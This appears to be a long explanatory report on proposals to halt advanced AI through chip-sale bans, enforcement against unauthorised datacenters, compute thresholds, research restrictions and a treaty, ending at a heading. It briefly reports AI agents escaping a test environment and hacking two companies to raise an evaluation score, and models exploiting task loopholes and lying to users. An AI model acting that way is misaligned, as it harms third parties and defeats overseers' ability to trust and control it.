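# Restricting Advanced AI in the Short Term: Bans on Chip Sales, Enforcement Against Unauthorised Datacenters, and a Non-Proliferation Treaty

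## The three proposals and the reasons given for them

Since 2023, researchers, campaigners and a few legislators have proposed that governments stop anyone from building more capable artificial intelligence (AI) until someone can show that it is safe. Three measures recur in their plans. Governments would end or restrict sales of the specialised chips that AI needs. They would act against datacenters that break the rules, by force if necessary. They would also commit one another to both measures through a treaty like the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The proposers mainly fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, and want to postpone it by years or decades.

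### Training, inference and the chips behind both

A present-day AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The biggest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them. During training, a computer feeds the model examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this for weeks or months. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers, as when someone types a question into a chatbot. Running a model takes far less hardware than training it, so a model trained at a vast site can later run at a much smaller one.

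Engineers measure the computation in a training run in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, says in the *Summary* of its draft treaty that developers had trained about thirty models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. The Nvidia H100, a common yardstick for AI chips, is rated at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At that speed, one H100 would take about 320 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, and ten thousand would take about twelve days. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

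If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online companion to the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives rough figures for the scale of AI datacenters. An H100 chip costs around $30,000 and draws about as much power as an average American home. The largest datacenters hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips and use as much electricity as a small city. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months.

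An AI developer needs computing power, data and algorithms. The last two are information, and anybody can copy them at almost no cost. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, a forum post of February 2026, concludes from this that hardware is the only physical choke point. Inspectors can count AI chips. The chips are expensive, and a leading model needs at least thousands of them. Nearly all come from a handful of firms, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones.

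People who favour chip controls disagree about how much those controls make possible. The forum post says a chip factory is hard to hide and a datacenter is easy to hide, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares's companion site says large datacenters are easy to spot from orbit because of their size, heat and power lines. Both could be right, since a site with a hundred thousand chips is much easier to find than one with a few hundred. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, rates tracking new chips as considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. If so, each year of unrestricted sales makes it harder to find the chips later.

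### Why the measures come as a set

A ban on chip sales is not enough on its own, because buyers can get computing capacity without buying chips. The United States already restricts direct exports of certain advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese organisations get round the restriction by renting capacity in other countries, according to TechRadar's *'We're going to keep it all in this country'*. A sales ban also does not cover the chips that buyers already own. Addressing both problems requires a treaty that holds the states that make chips and the states that host datacenters to the same rules.

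An unenforced treaty also fails, because a state that cheats or never joins gains what the others have given up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that inspection can expose secret violations but cannot prevent open ones. Against these they rely first on export controls, then on diplomacy and sanctions, and finally on any means states have of disrupting a project.

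Enforcement needs both the treaty and control of chips. Without an agreed rule, a strike on a datacenter is just one state's attack on another's industry. Enforcement may also come too late if chips are not controlled. Scher and colleagues concede that a country with a stock of AI chips could break out of an agreement quickly, leaving the others little time to react, whereas a country that had to rebuild the whole supply chain might need a decade or more. They still leave existing chips in place so that people can go on using present AI, and they rely on inspection to compensate for the shorter warning.

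### From a magazine article to draft treaties

On 29 March 2023 an open letter asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in TIME the same day, Yudkowsky (2023) explained that he had not signed because the letter asked for too little. The article already contains all three measures: an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, tracking of every GPU sold, and a readiness to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike.

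Later that year Miotti (2023), with Akash Wasil, put the cap into treaty language in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The treaty would prohibit anything above 10²⁴ FLOP, require self-reporting of large concentrations of hardware and commit its parties to negotiating an enforcement agency. The MIRI draft of November 2025, which MIRI summarised for a wider public in May 2026, is much more detailed. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that moves every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities, restricts some research and provides for action against violators. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed a "hardwired pause" of about ten years. Factories would stop making chips capable of training and instead make inference-only chips, which run approved models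 well but are impractical for training new ones.

A run of incidents in 2026 brought these ideas into mainstream debate, above all the July breach, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into the companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). None of the three measures is in force as proposed. The ban on superintelligence reported in September (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026) was still a bill before Congress in November (Kyler, *Reining in AI is a world-wide effort*, 2026). Washington and Beijing have agreed only on a dialogue and a channel for incidents.

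### The argument for a stop

The case for a stop has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A superintelligence built with present methods may be impossible to control.
2. Nobody can tell in advance which training run will produce a dangerous system.
3. Such a system endangers everyone, whoever builds it and wherever.
4. A stop must therefore cover the whole world, and states must enforce it.

**Control.** A model's behaviour comes from training rather than from code that engineers write line by line. The resulting weights are largely opaque, so nobody can say with confidence why a model made a choice or adjust the weights by hand to give it a particular goal. Scher and colleagues add that users can still trick current models into forbidden outputs, and that these models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. The argument is that if developers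 cannot solve these easier problems, they are not about to solve the harder one of controlling superintelligence, where a failure would allow no second attempt.

MIRI holds that catastrophe is the most likely outcome, but the argument also works with much lower odds. Scher and colleagues mostly rest it on a 10 per cent chance of extinction, a level of risk that no government tolerates in the nuclear industry, for example. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more, assuming AI comes to outperform humans at every task. These estimates are opinions, and nobody has a track record in forecasting such an event.

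Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, is the critic with the most at stake. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks of AI and calls for slower progress. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so building AI is not like throwing dice with fixed odds. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the practical problems of today's systems, but doubts that careful operation will be enough for future ones.

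Some developers hope that AI will do the missing safety research itself. Scher and colleagues see a dilemma in this, because a system weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve the problem, and one strong enough to solve it may not be trustworthy. Amodei is surely right that the risk depends on how developers build AI, but that does not count against a stop, since stopping is also a choice about how to build. The disagreement is over whether developers could make the risk low enough by taking care at close to the present pace, and no experiment short of building the advanced AI would settle it.

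Scher and colleagues want limits set low, well before dangerous abilities appear, because developers have no reliable way to forecast when that will happen. They also want to act early because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to police inference as well as training, which means watching far more machines far more closely.

Amodei would rather regulate AI by what a model can do than cap computing power, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language summary of his essay. His rule would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and he proposes no values for them. There are good reasons to favour this approach. FLOP measure the amount of computation used, not how dangerous a model is, and Miotti's treaty text describes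 its own thresholds as "imperfect proxies". The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has also fallen about threefold each year, so a fixed cap allows more capable models over time. A low cap, meanwhile, rules out many harmless training runs.

A capability test can only be run on a model that has been at least partly trained. The MIRI draft provides for checks partway through mid-sized training runs, but this assumes that the tests work, and in the July breach the agents broke out of a test in order to score better on it. Capability thresholds could usefully narrow a compute cap, but they cannot replace it if dangerous abilities may appear without warning.

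Yudkowsky called superintelligence a technology that "can have no true owner". If nobody can control it, a cautious country gains nothing by building it first, and loses everything if a careless one does. In remarks quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The disagreement depends on whether builders can control a superintelligence. If they can, the first to have one may hold unmatched power, so it matters enormously who that is. Scher and colleagues answer that even this outcome would be alarming, since under present conditions perhaps one to ten individuals would hold that power. Amodei does accept, on a smaller scale, that one careless builder can endanger everyone else. He wants binding rules for AI companies because a single firm that ignores them could endanger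 the public.

Another objection is that societies usually cope with dangerous technology by building defences. Scher and colleagues reply that some weapons favour the attacker, possibly including biological ones, and that even where defence eventually wins, attackers may be ahead for a time. They think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against. They support this judgement with examples but give no estimate.

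**A global stop.** Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China also paused, but without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer would likely take a couple of years to catch up. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's similar estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

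This is a rough estimate of how soon a rival would reach today's frontier. It doesn't predict when anyone would reach superintelligence, because Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how far beyond the frontier that is. Catching up is also easier than going further. Fithian remarks that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI alone, which suggests that a Chinese developer might catch up in months and then advance more slowly.

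So a unilateral pause could still be useful. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who worked with Fithian on the hardwired pause, thinks a pause by the United States might interest China in joining. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* starts with an American pause on capability gains as a stopgap until better rules are ready. The government could enforce it by making companies use all their computing power for inference. Neither suggestion would provide the decade or more that the proposers want, for which they need other countries to take part.

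Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by Fithian, Holliday and an economist colleague, argues that a global pause is feasible and could last ten years or longer. It considers only the case in which the United States and China both want to pause and each needs proof that the other is doing so. It therefore shows how an agreement might hold, but not how the two governments would come to want one. MIRI admits that the political will does not exist today, but expects a crisis, public pressure or a better understanding of the danger to create it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* treats international feasibility as one of the hard questions, and likewise warns against assuming that political will will not change.

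A stop has drawbacks even if it succeeds. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and a stop would delay such benefits. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up useful abilities and that an authoritarian government could exploit measures such as monitoring training runs and tracking researchers, but they expect worse abuses from an unregulated race.

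Waiting may even add danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses while the supply of computing power keeps growing. In one scenario, an initial twelve-month pause adds 0.0282 of exposure to risk during the wait and saves 0.201 afterwards, when the laboratory catches up faster. If the pause starts later than about month 13, it raises the total risk. The saving depends on growth in computing power, which a halt to chip production would largely remove. Without that growth, a pause in which nobody learns anything only adds exposure in the model. The case for a chip ban would therefore depend on what people accomplished while it lasted, especially in safety research.

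### Other reasons for wanting a stop

People can support a stop without believing any of this about superintelligence. Scher and colleagues list the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and biological weapons, wars that begin because one side fears AI will undermine its deterrent, mass unemployment, and the concentration of power through surveillance and propaganda. In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) mentions acquaintances who know little about the safety literature and want AI slowed because of its effect on jobs. The same post cites an AP-NORC poll from early October in which 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

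These motives widen support for a stop, but they do not all call for the same kind. The hardwired pause would halt training but leave inference running so that the economy could keep profiting from existing models. This addresses the fear that a future model will be uncontrollable, but it offers much less to a worker whose job an existing model can already do, or to a government worried about the cyberattacks that existing models make possible.

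## Deciding what to restrict: training runs, chips and cluster sizes

A government that wants to stop the training of more capable AI has to say exactly what it forbids. Nobody can reliably predict what a finished system will be able to do, so Scher and colleagues, like most other drafters, would limit the computation used in training, which a developer can calculate in advance and an inspector can check.

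Governments have already used compute thresholds for milder purposes. According to LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the first example was an executive order that President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked. The European Union put a compute threshold into its AI Act in 2024, and California's governor vetoed a bill that contained another. These measures use a threshold to decide which developers must file extra reports or take extra precautions. A badly chosen threshold would do much more damage in a moratorium, because it would determine which models nobody may build.

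*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that statutes should cover large AI developers instead of particular models. That could work well for a law about how known companies behave. But a worldwide ban also has to cover developers unknown to regulators, who may be detectable only through their hardware.

### What a rule can measure

The usual choice is to restrict the total FLOP in a training run. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, favour this measure because it is objective. But two developers who each use 10²⁴ operations can produce very different models if one has better data or algorithms.

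The rules must also specify how to count operations, because AI chips can work with numbers 8, 16 or 32 bits long and work faster with shorter ones. Miotti defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation and gives no conversion for shorter formats. Scher and colleagues use the higher of the total in the developer's format and its 16-bit equivalent, so that nobody can lower the count by switching formats.

Developers usually pre-train a model on a huge dataset, then improve its skills and behaviour through post-training. Scher and colleagues set a lower limit for post-training (10²³ FLOP) than for pre-training, mainly because of models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP each, and anyone can download the weights of many of them. Governments cannot recall downloaded copies, but they could stop people from making large improvements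 to them. Since the limit applies to each run, a finished treaty would need a rule for adding up successive runs on the same model.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes counting all the computation that contributes to a model's output, including data preparation, training and inference. If another AI system produced some of the training data, its computation counts too, back to the point where a human made a significant change. This would stop a developer from hiding a large effort behind a small final run. The rule would be hard to apply to text collected from the web, much of which has no record of how it was produced.

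A rule can also limit computing speed, measured in FLOP per second. An inspector can work out a cluster's top speed before any training starts, whereas the total for a run builds up over weeks. But a slow cluster can reach the same total as a fast one by running for longer. Al Ramiah and colleagues also consider memory speed and the bandwidth between chips, since a processor does no useful arithmetic while it waits for data. They think these measures are too complicated and variable to trigger a ban, but useful in an investigation.

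### The limits that people have proposed

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in four proposals, including *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and others, 2025). The table below adds Miotti's earlier treaty and follows the original wording of the other proposals where the comparison differs from it.

| Proposal | Ban on training above | Oversight from | Limits on computing speed |
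|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 treaty | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP (regulation) | No figure |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ for post-training | 10²² FLOP (approval and monitoring) | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP, as an example | No separate figure | 10²⁰ FLOP/s, as an example |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP (licence) | Licence from 10¹⁷ FLOP/s; ban above 10¹⁹ |
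| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP, counting inference | 10²⁵ FLOP (reporting) | Reporting from 10¹⁸ FLOP/s; ban above 10²⁰ |

Two entries are uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10²⁵ FLOP as a prohibition in the paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues, which Koopmanschap co-wrote. But the paper's discussion of thresholds mentions 10²⁵ only as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, and describes it as a ceiling above which a run gets more scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten also say Aguirre would require a licence from 10²⁵ FLOP, but his provision on compute accounting requires developers to report their totals.

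The proposed bans set thresholds ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. A ban at the lower threshold would forbid training runs that were already ordinary in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights are public, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ because they expect models trained with that much compute to be safe with the algorithms of 2025, and to leave a margin for better algorithms. They compare their limit to those in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which were so low that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships. Their technical body could still permit larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

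Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP was above every existing model when he proposed it, but it may not be now. If each chip in Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra ran at half the 16-bit speed of an H100, the training run took at least 5 to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and newer, faster chips would raise that figure. A cap at 10²⁷ would freeze development at about the present frontier, while a cap at 10²⁴ would limit new models to at most 1/500 of Astra's training compute.

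The proposals also have different aims. Aguirre wants the cap to prevent a runaway superintelligence, and relies on strict legal liability and safety standards to control less powerful systems. He concedes that a computing limit is unlikely to prevent AI that could seriously disrupt society unless it is quite low. Scher and colleagues want AI development to stop well before that point, so a cap at today's frontier would be too high for their purposes.

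### Which chips count, and how many

A limit on training is only as effective as the controls on the hardware that could be used to exceed it. The MIRI draft defines AI chips as specialised circuits designed primarily for AI computations, including GPUs and Google's TPUs. The definition may also cover other hardware that can be effectively repurposed for AI. A broader category, advanced computer chips, includes any chip made with a 28-nanometre or finer manufacturing process.

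Scher and colleagues admit that no sharp line separates AI chips from other chips, and they leave the precise definition to an annex. Inspectors could currently recognise an AI chip by its large high-bandwidth memory and its specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the operation that dominates AI work. Because chip designs will change, the draft relies mainly on total computing capacity, and defines a covered cluster as any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of capacity.

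Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if their owner has networked them to work on the same task. A home internet connection is slower than 25 gigabits a second. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would fall just outside the rule, but it would cover three in one building, or a single Nvidia GB200 NVL72, a cabinet-sized system of linked chips.

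The choice of 16 depends on how long a small cluster needs for a large training run:

time in seconds = C ÷ (N × S × U)

Here C is the total FLOP, N the number of chips, S the rated speed of each chip, and U the fraction of that speed it achieves in practice. An H100 performs about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, twice its 16-bit speed. A cluster of 16 H100s at 50 per cent utilisation performs 16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. It reaches 10²² FLOP in about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days. Reaching 10²⁴ FLOP takes a hundred times as long, about two years.

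Someone with an undeclared cluster could easily do a training run large enough to be monitored, but one large enough to be banned would take a very long time. Sixteen H100s, the proposed limit, cost about $500,000 in 2025, which very few individuals would spend. A lower limit would affect more people and be harder to enforce, since small clusters are difficult to find, but Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to drop to eight.

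By the same formula, a cluster of 16 H100s, too small to have to be declared, would reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days. Anyone with half a million dollars could therefore download a powerful model and break the limit without having to declare any chips. The cluster limit is much less effective at enforcing the post-training limit than at enforcing the ban on large new models.

### How a fixed limit weakens over time

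In comments on a draft report on AI policy for California, LawAI warned that numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete, partly because algorithms become more efficient. The computation needed for a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year, and how soon thresholds become obsolete depends on whether that continues.

If the computation needed falls by a factor of r each year, a model that needs C₀ operations today will need C₀ ÷ rᵗ after t years. The time until a smaller amount C is enough is therefore:

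t = log(C₀ ÷ C) ÷ log(r)

For a fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP, C₀ ÷ C is 100. With r at 3, t is 2 ÷ 0.477, or about 4.2 years. By then, 16 undeclared H100s could do in a week what takes them two years today. The next table gives results for other rates and for a fall from 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP. After a fall to 10²⁴, a developer could match a model at about today's frontier without breaking the MIRI draft's ban.

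| Yearly fall in computation needed | From 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP | From 10²⁷ to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 5.0 years | 7.5 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 16 times | 1.7 years | 2.5 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The rate of 2.5 comes from a study of image recognition that Aguirre cites. The rates of 6, 16 and 60 are assumptions, not measurements, and show how much depends on this number. The true rate is uncertain, partly because estimates differ in what they include. An estimate that includes better data and post-training will be higher than one that includes only model design. Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of average progress.

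These calculations describe how little compute people need to repeat what someone has already done. They don't show that a run of 10²² FLOP could ever produce a superintelligence. But they mean that a limit with a comfortable margin today could lose it within a few years, or within months if there is another breakthrough.

Governments could keep lowering the limit, and Miotti's treaty has them review it at least once a year. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a way of choosing the new value. Regulators would give models a broad set of capability tests and lower the limit whenever a model matched an earlier one's results using less computation. Because such tests are imprecise, regulators would add a substantial safety margin. But each reduction brings more and smaller clusters under control, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden clusters to be the first part of enforcement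 to fail as this happens.

### Restricting research

Scher and colleagues conclude that a limit on computation cannot last unless governments also restrict the research that erodes it. They worry about sudden breakthroughs as well as steady progress. Someone might find an approach to AI that needs far less computation than present methods, and counting chips would then achieve little.

The MIRI draft restricts four areas of research:

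- better methods for training general-purpose AI;
- ways to train outside monitored facilities or get round the thresholds;
- advances in making AI chips;
- more powerful or efficient chip designs.

An international office would sort this work into controlled research, which governments monitor, and banned research, which nobody may conduct, fund, teach or publish. Research on specific applications such as drug discovery or climate modelling would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

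An agency in each country would keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punish violations and receive reports of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors would check that training runs above 10²² FLOP used only methods on an approved list, since an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research.

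Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because few people can do such work. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 research staff, and cite an industry figure who would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. Watching 5,000 employees of well-known companies is plausible, but it would not help much against a newcomer with a good idea. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on an alternative approach in secret.

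There are precedents for restricting research. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even at a private company. The courts have not settled whether this is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international centre kept former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills. In 1975, biologists voluntarily agreed not to do certain dangerous experiments with DNA. These cases show that governments and scientists can restrict research, but Scher and colleagues do not claim they prove that the restrictions they propose would work.

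Besides secrecy and free speech, the hardest problem is deciding which research to ban. A technique that lets a medical model learn from fewer examples may do the same for a general-purpose one, and its inventor may not know whether it does until others have tried it. Work on making models follow instructions can improve both their safety and their usefulness. An office that read the ban broadly would stop a lot of harmless science, but a narrow reading would allow the efficiency gains that the ban exists to prevent. Scher and colleagues say that research bans are normally a bad idea, and defend this one only as necessary.

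The ban could be useful even if it worked imperfectly. If it cut the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to about 1.7, the fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP would take 8.4 years instead of 4.2. Nobody knows whether it could do that, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans on the rate of decline for future study. A single discovery on the scale of the transformer, made in secret or in a country outside the agreement, would equal nearly two years of progress at the old rate.

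### Ways round a limit on training

A model can also improve without any further training. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have built models that solve harder problems by using more computation on each answer. A cap on training leaves out this computation, but Aguirre's cap on total computation includes it, and his speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP a second would restrict how much a system could use at once. To enforce these limits, governments would have to meter the everyday use of AI as well as its training.

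Scher and colleagues would leave most inference unrestricted. They judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to make much progress towards superintelligence by doing research themselves. Governments would have to reassess this for the models of 2026, and if those models did seem capable enough, limiting training would no longer be sufficient.

Developers might also spread a training run over many small sites. The chips in a large run normally have to exchange data very quickly, so they are kept in one building. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind that achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. If slow connections didn't reduce efficiency, ten groups of 16 H100s in different places could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days, using about $5 million of chips.

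The MIRI draft already forbids this, because it counts chips that work together on a task as one cluster, however slow the links between them. It also restricts research into distributed training and calls on governments to make reasonable efforts to notice when someone is collecting chips. The law would be clear, but each site would look like a permitted small cluster, so an inspector would have to discover the connection between them, perhaps from sales records or an informant.

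Consumer graphics cards are a more distant problem. They do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips but usually have much less memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and Nvidia's RTX 5080 gaming card has 16, so a large model has to be split across many more gaming cards. The draft could treat such cards as AI chips if people can effectively repurpose them. A few old gaming consoles would fall far below the cluster limit. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine whether consumer hardware could break an agreement.

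The distinction will matter less if hardware and algorithms keep improving. Aguirre warns that a fixed limit on speed would eventually apply to very small clusters or even single GPUs. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if progress continued at its historical rate. They doubt that anyone could monitor all those machines, and think it would be wrong to try.

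## Stopping the sale and production of new AI chips

The fewer AI chips there are, the harder it is to secretly exceed a limit on training. David Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, argues that governments can stop AI only by targeting the chips. They could do so at several points between a chip's design and its installation in a datacenter, and the point they choose determines who loses access and how soon.

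### From lithography machine to server

Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and AMD is its main rival among companies that sell to outside customers. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei as firms that design chips for their own services.

Factories print these designs onto silicon with light. They print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes. According to Mint, shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from a single German firm, Zeiss. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips come from its 5-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run.

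The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of very fast memory placed beside it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make it. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory, and no other company offers it at a comparable scale or with as few defects. Finally, assemblers build the packaged chips into servers.

Controls on chip design would be weak, because a design is information and banning one company's products leaves its rivals free to sell theirs. Controlling lithography looks more promising. *AI breakout time*, a forum post, points out that when only one company can make an essential component, a government can control the whole supply chain by supervising or stopping that company. A $400 million lithography machine is also much easier to trace than a $40,000 chip. Anyone building a rival machine would first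 have to master cutting-edge optics and lasers, which have complex supply chains of their own.

If ASML stopped selling EUV machines tomorrow, few new chip factories could open, but existing ones could go on making AI chips for years with the many machines they already own. Stopping HBM production or advanced packaging would cut output much sooner, since Nvidia's leading training chips, such as the H100, H200 and B200, need both. It would also do less damage to other industries than closing the processor factories, which make smartphone processors too.

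Some AI chips, however, do not use HBM. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes a chip by the American company Cerebras that takes up a whole silicon wafer and has 44 gigabytes of memory on the wafer. It can train models as well as run them. Controlling only HBM would leave this chip on the market, so a government would also have to watch the processor factories.

### Bans, quotas and closed factories

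Governments can choose among five main designs, and could combine several of them.

| Design | Who loses access | What stays legal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on all sales | Every buyer | Using chips already in service | Companies that make chips for themselves sell nothing |
| Sales only among Parties | Non-Parties | Sales to monitored sites in member states | Smuggling, and factories in non-Parties |
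| Yearly cap on production | Buyers without a share of the quota | Production up to the cap | The total stock may still grow |
| Halt at factories that inspectors cannot monitor | Those factories' customers | Production at monitored factories | A state may refuse both inspection and closure |
| Switch to inference-only chips | Anyone who wants to train new frontier models | Running approved models | Engineers may adapt the chips for training |

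Google can have its TPUs made and install them in its own datacenters without selling any, so a ban on sales would also have to cover TSMC's deliveries to Google. That makes it in effect a ban on production. The MIRI draft's explanatory notes mention a total production ban as a fallback in case governments cannot monitor production or prevent smuggling. No new AI chips would then be diverted to unauthorised uses, but the world would lose their benefits in medicine, business and other permitted uses. Inspectors would still have to visit the factories to check that they were making only other kinds of chip.

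Even a total ban would leave existing chips in place. AI chips usually stay in service for only a few years, so computing capacity would fall as they were retired. It might fall more slowly than this suggests, since owners who could not buy replacements would have a strong reason to keep old chips running.

A yearly cap gives governments more control over total computing capacity. If manufacturers may add P H100-equivalents a year and each chip lasts L years, the stock eventually settles at P × L. With a cap of one million and a life of five years, it would settle at five million. The cap has to apply to computing power rather than the number of chips, because manufacturers could otherwise comply while making each chip faster.

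Without a cap on computing power, a pause becomes less stable the longer it lasts, even if everybody complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a plan in which the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors count chips and audit datacenters. Such an agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. As computing power accumulates, a country that cheats can advance faster, which leaves the other less time to respond, even though neither side's AI has improved during the pause.

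Continued chip production during a pause could make secret training runs much faster. Suppose a run would take a year on 1 per cent of the world's chips when the pause begins. If the stock doubled every year for five years, it would be 32 times larger, and the same run would take about 11 days on 1 per cent of it. Better algorithms would shorten the time further. The doubling rate is only an example, but any long pause needs either a cap on the stock or inspectors who can find ever smaller diversions of chips.

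According to Koopmanschap and Barten, closing factories that inspectors cannot monitor is feasible for now because the world has only a handful of relevant plants. They judge that a factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build in secret. However, inspections would not stop a government from openly running an unmonitored factory.

### Article VI of the MIRI draft

Article VI of the MIRI draft permits chip sales among Parties and halts production wherever inspectors cannot track it. Monitoring would start at the factories that make processors and HBM, and follow each chip through packaging, testing, assembly and sale to its installation in a monitored facility. Inspectors would also track important inputs such as EUV machines, so that nobody could build a secret supply chain.

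Sales of chips between Parties would have a presumption of approval, meaning that officials would allow a sale unless they had a reason to refuse it. Sales to non-Parties would have a presumption of denial. The draft is stricter about chipmaking machines, with no presumption of approval even for sales between Parties.

Chips and chipmaking machines are treated differently because a government might join the treaty, buy what it needs and then withdraw. The chips it bought would be obsolete within a few years, but a complete chip industry could supply the country for many years. Caution about machines therefore protects the other members for much longer than the same caution about chips.

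These rules also give states a reason to join. A member could own and even manufacture AI chips under supervision, without other states acting against it. A non-Party could still rent computing power inside a member state, where inspectors would check that nobody used the rented chips for prohibited training. If this proved too generous, members could stop renting chips to non-Parties or cut off their access to AI models.

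Tracking would have to prevent diversions such as the one alleged in a Californian indictment of October 2026, which, according to *5G CATS* (2026), involves more than $300 million of servers routed to China. It would not stop members from accumulating more computing power in monitored datacenters, because the draft deliberately allows chip production to continue. If the coalition fell apart, members could turn all of that computing power to training. Adding a production cap to the draft could reduce this danger, but would lose some of the benefits the draft is meant to keep.

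### China's own factories

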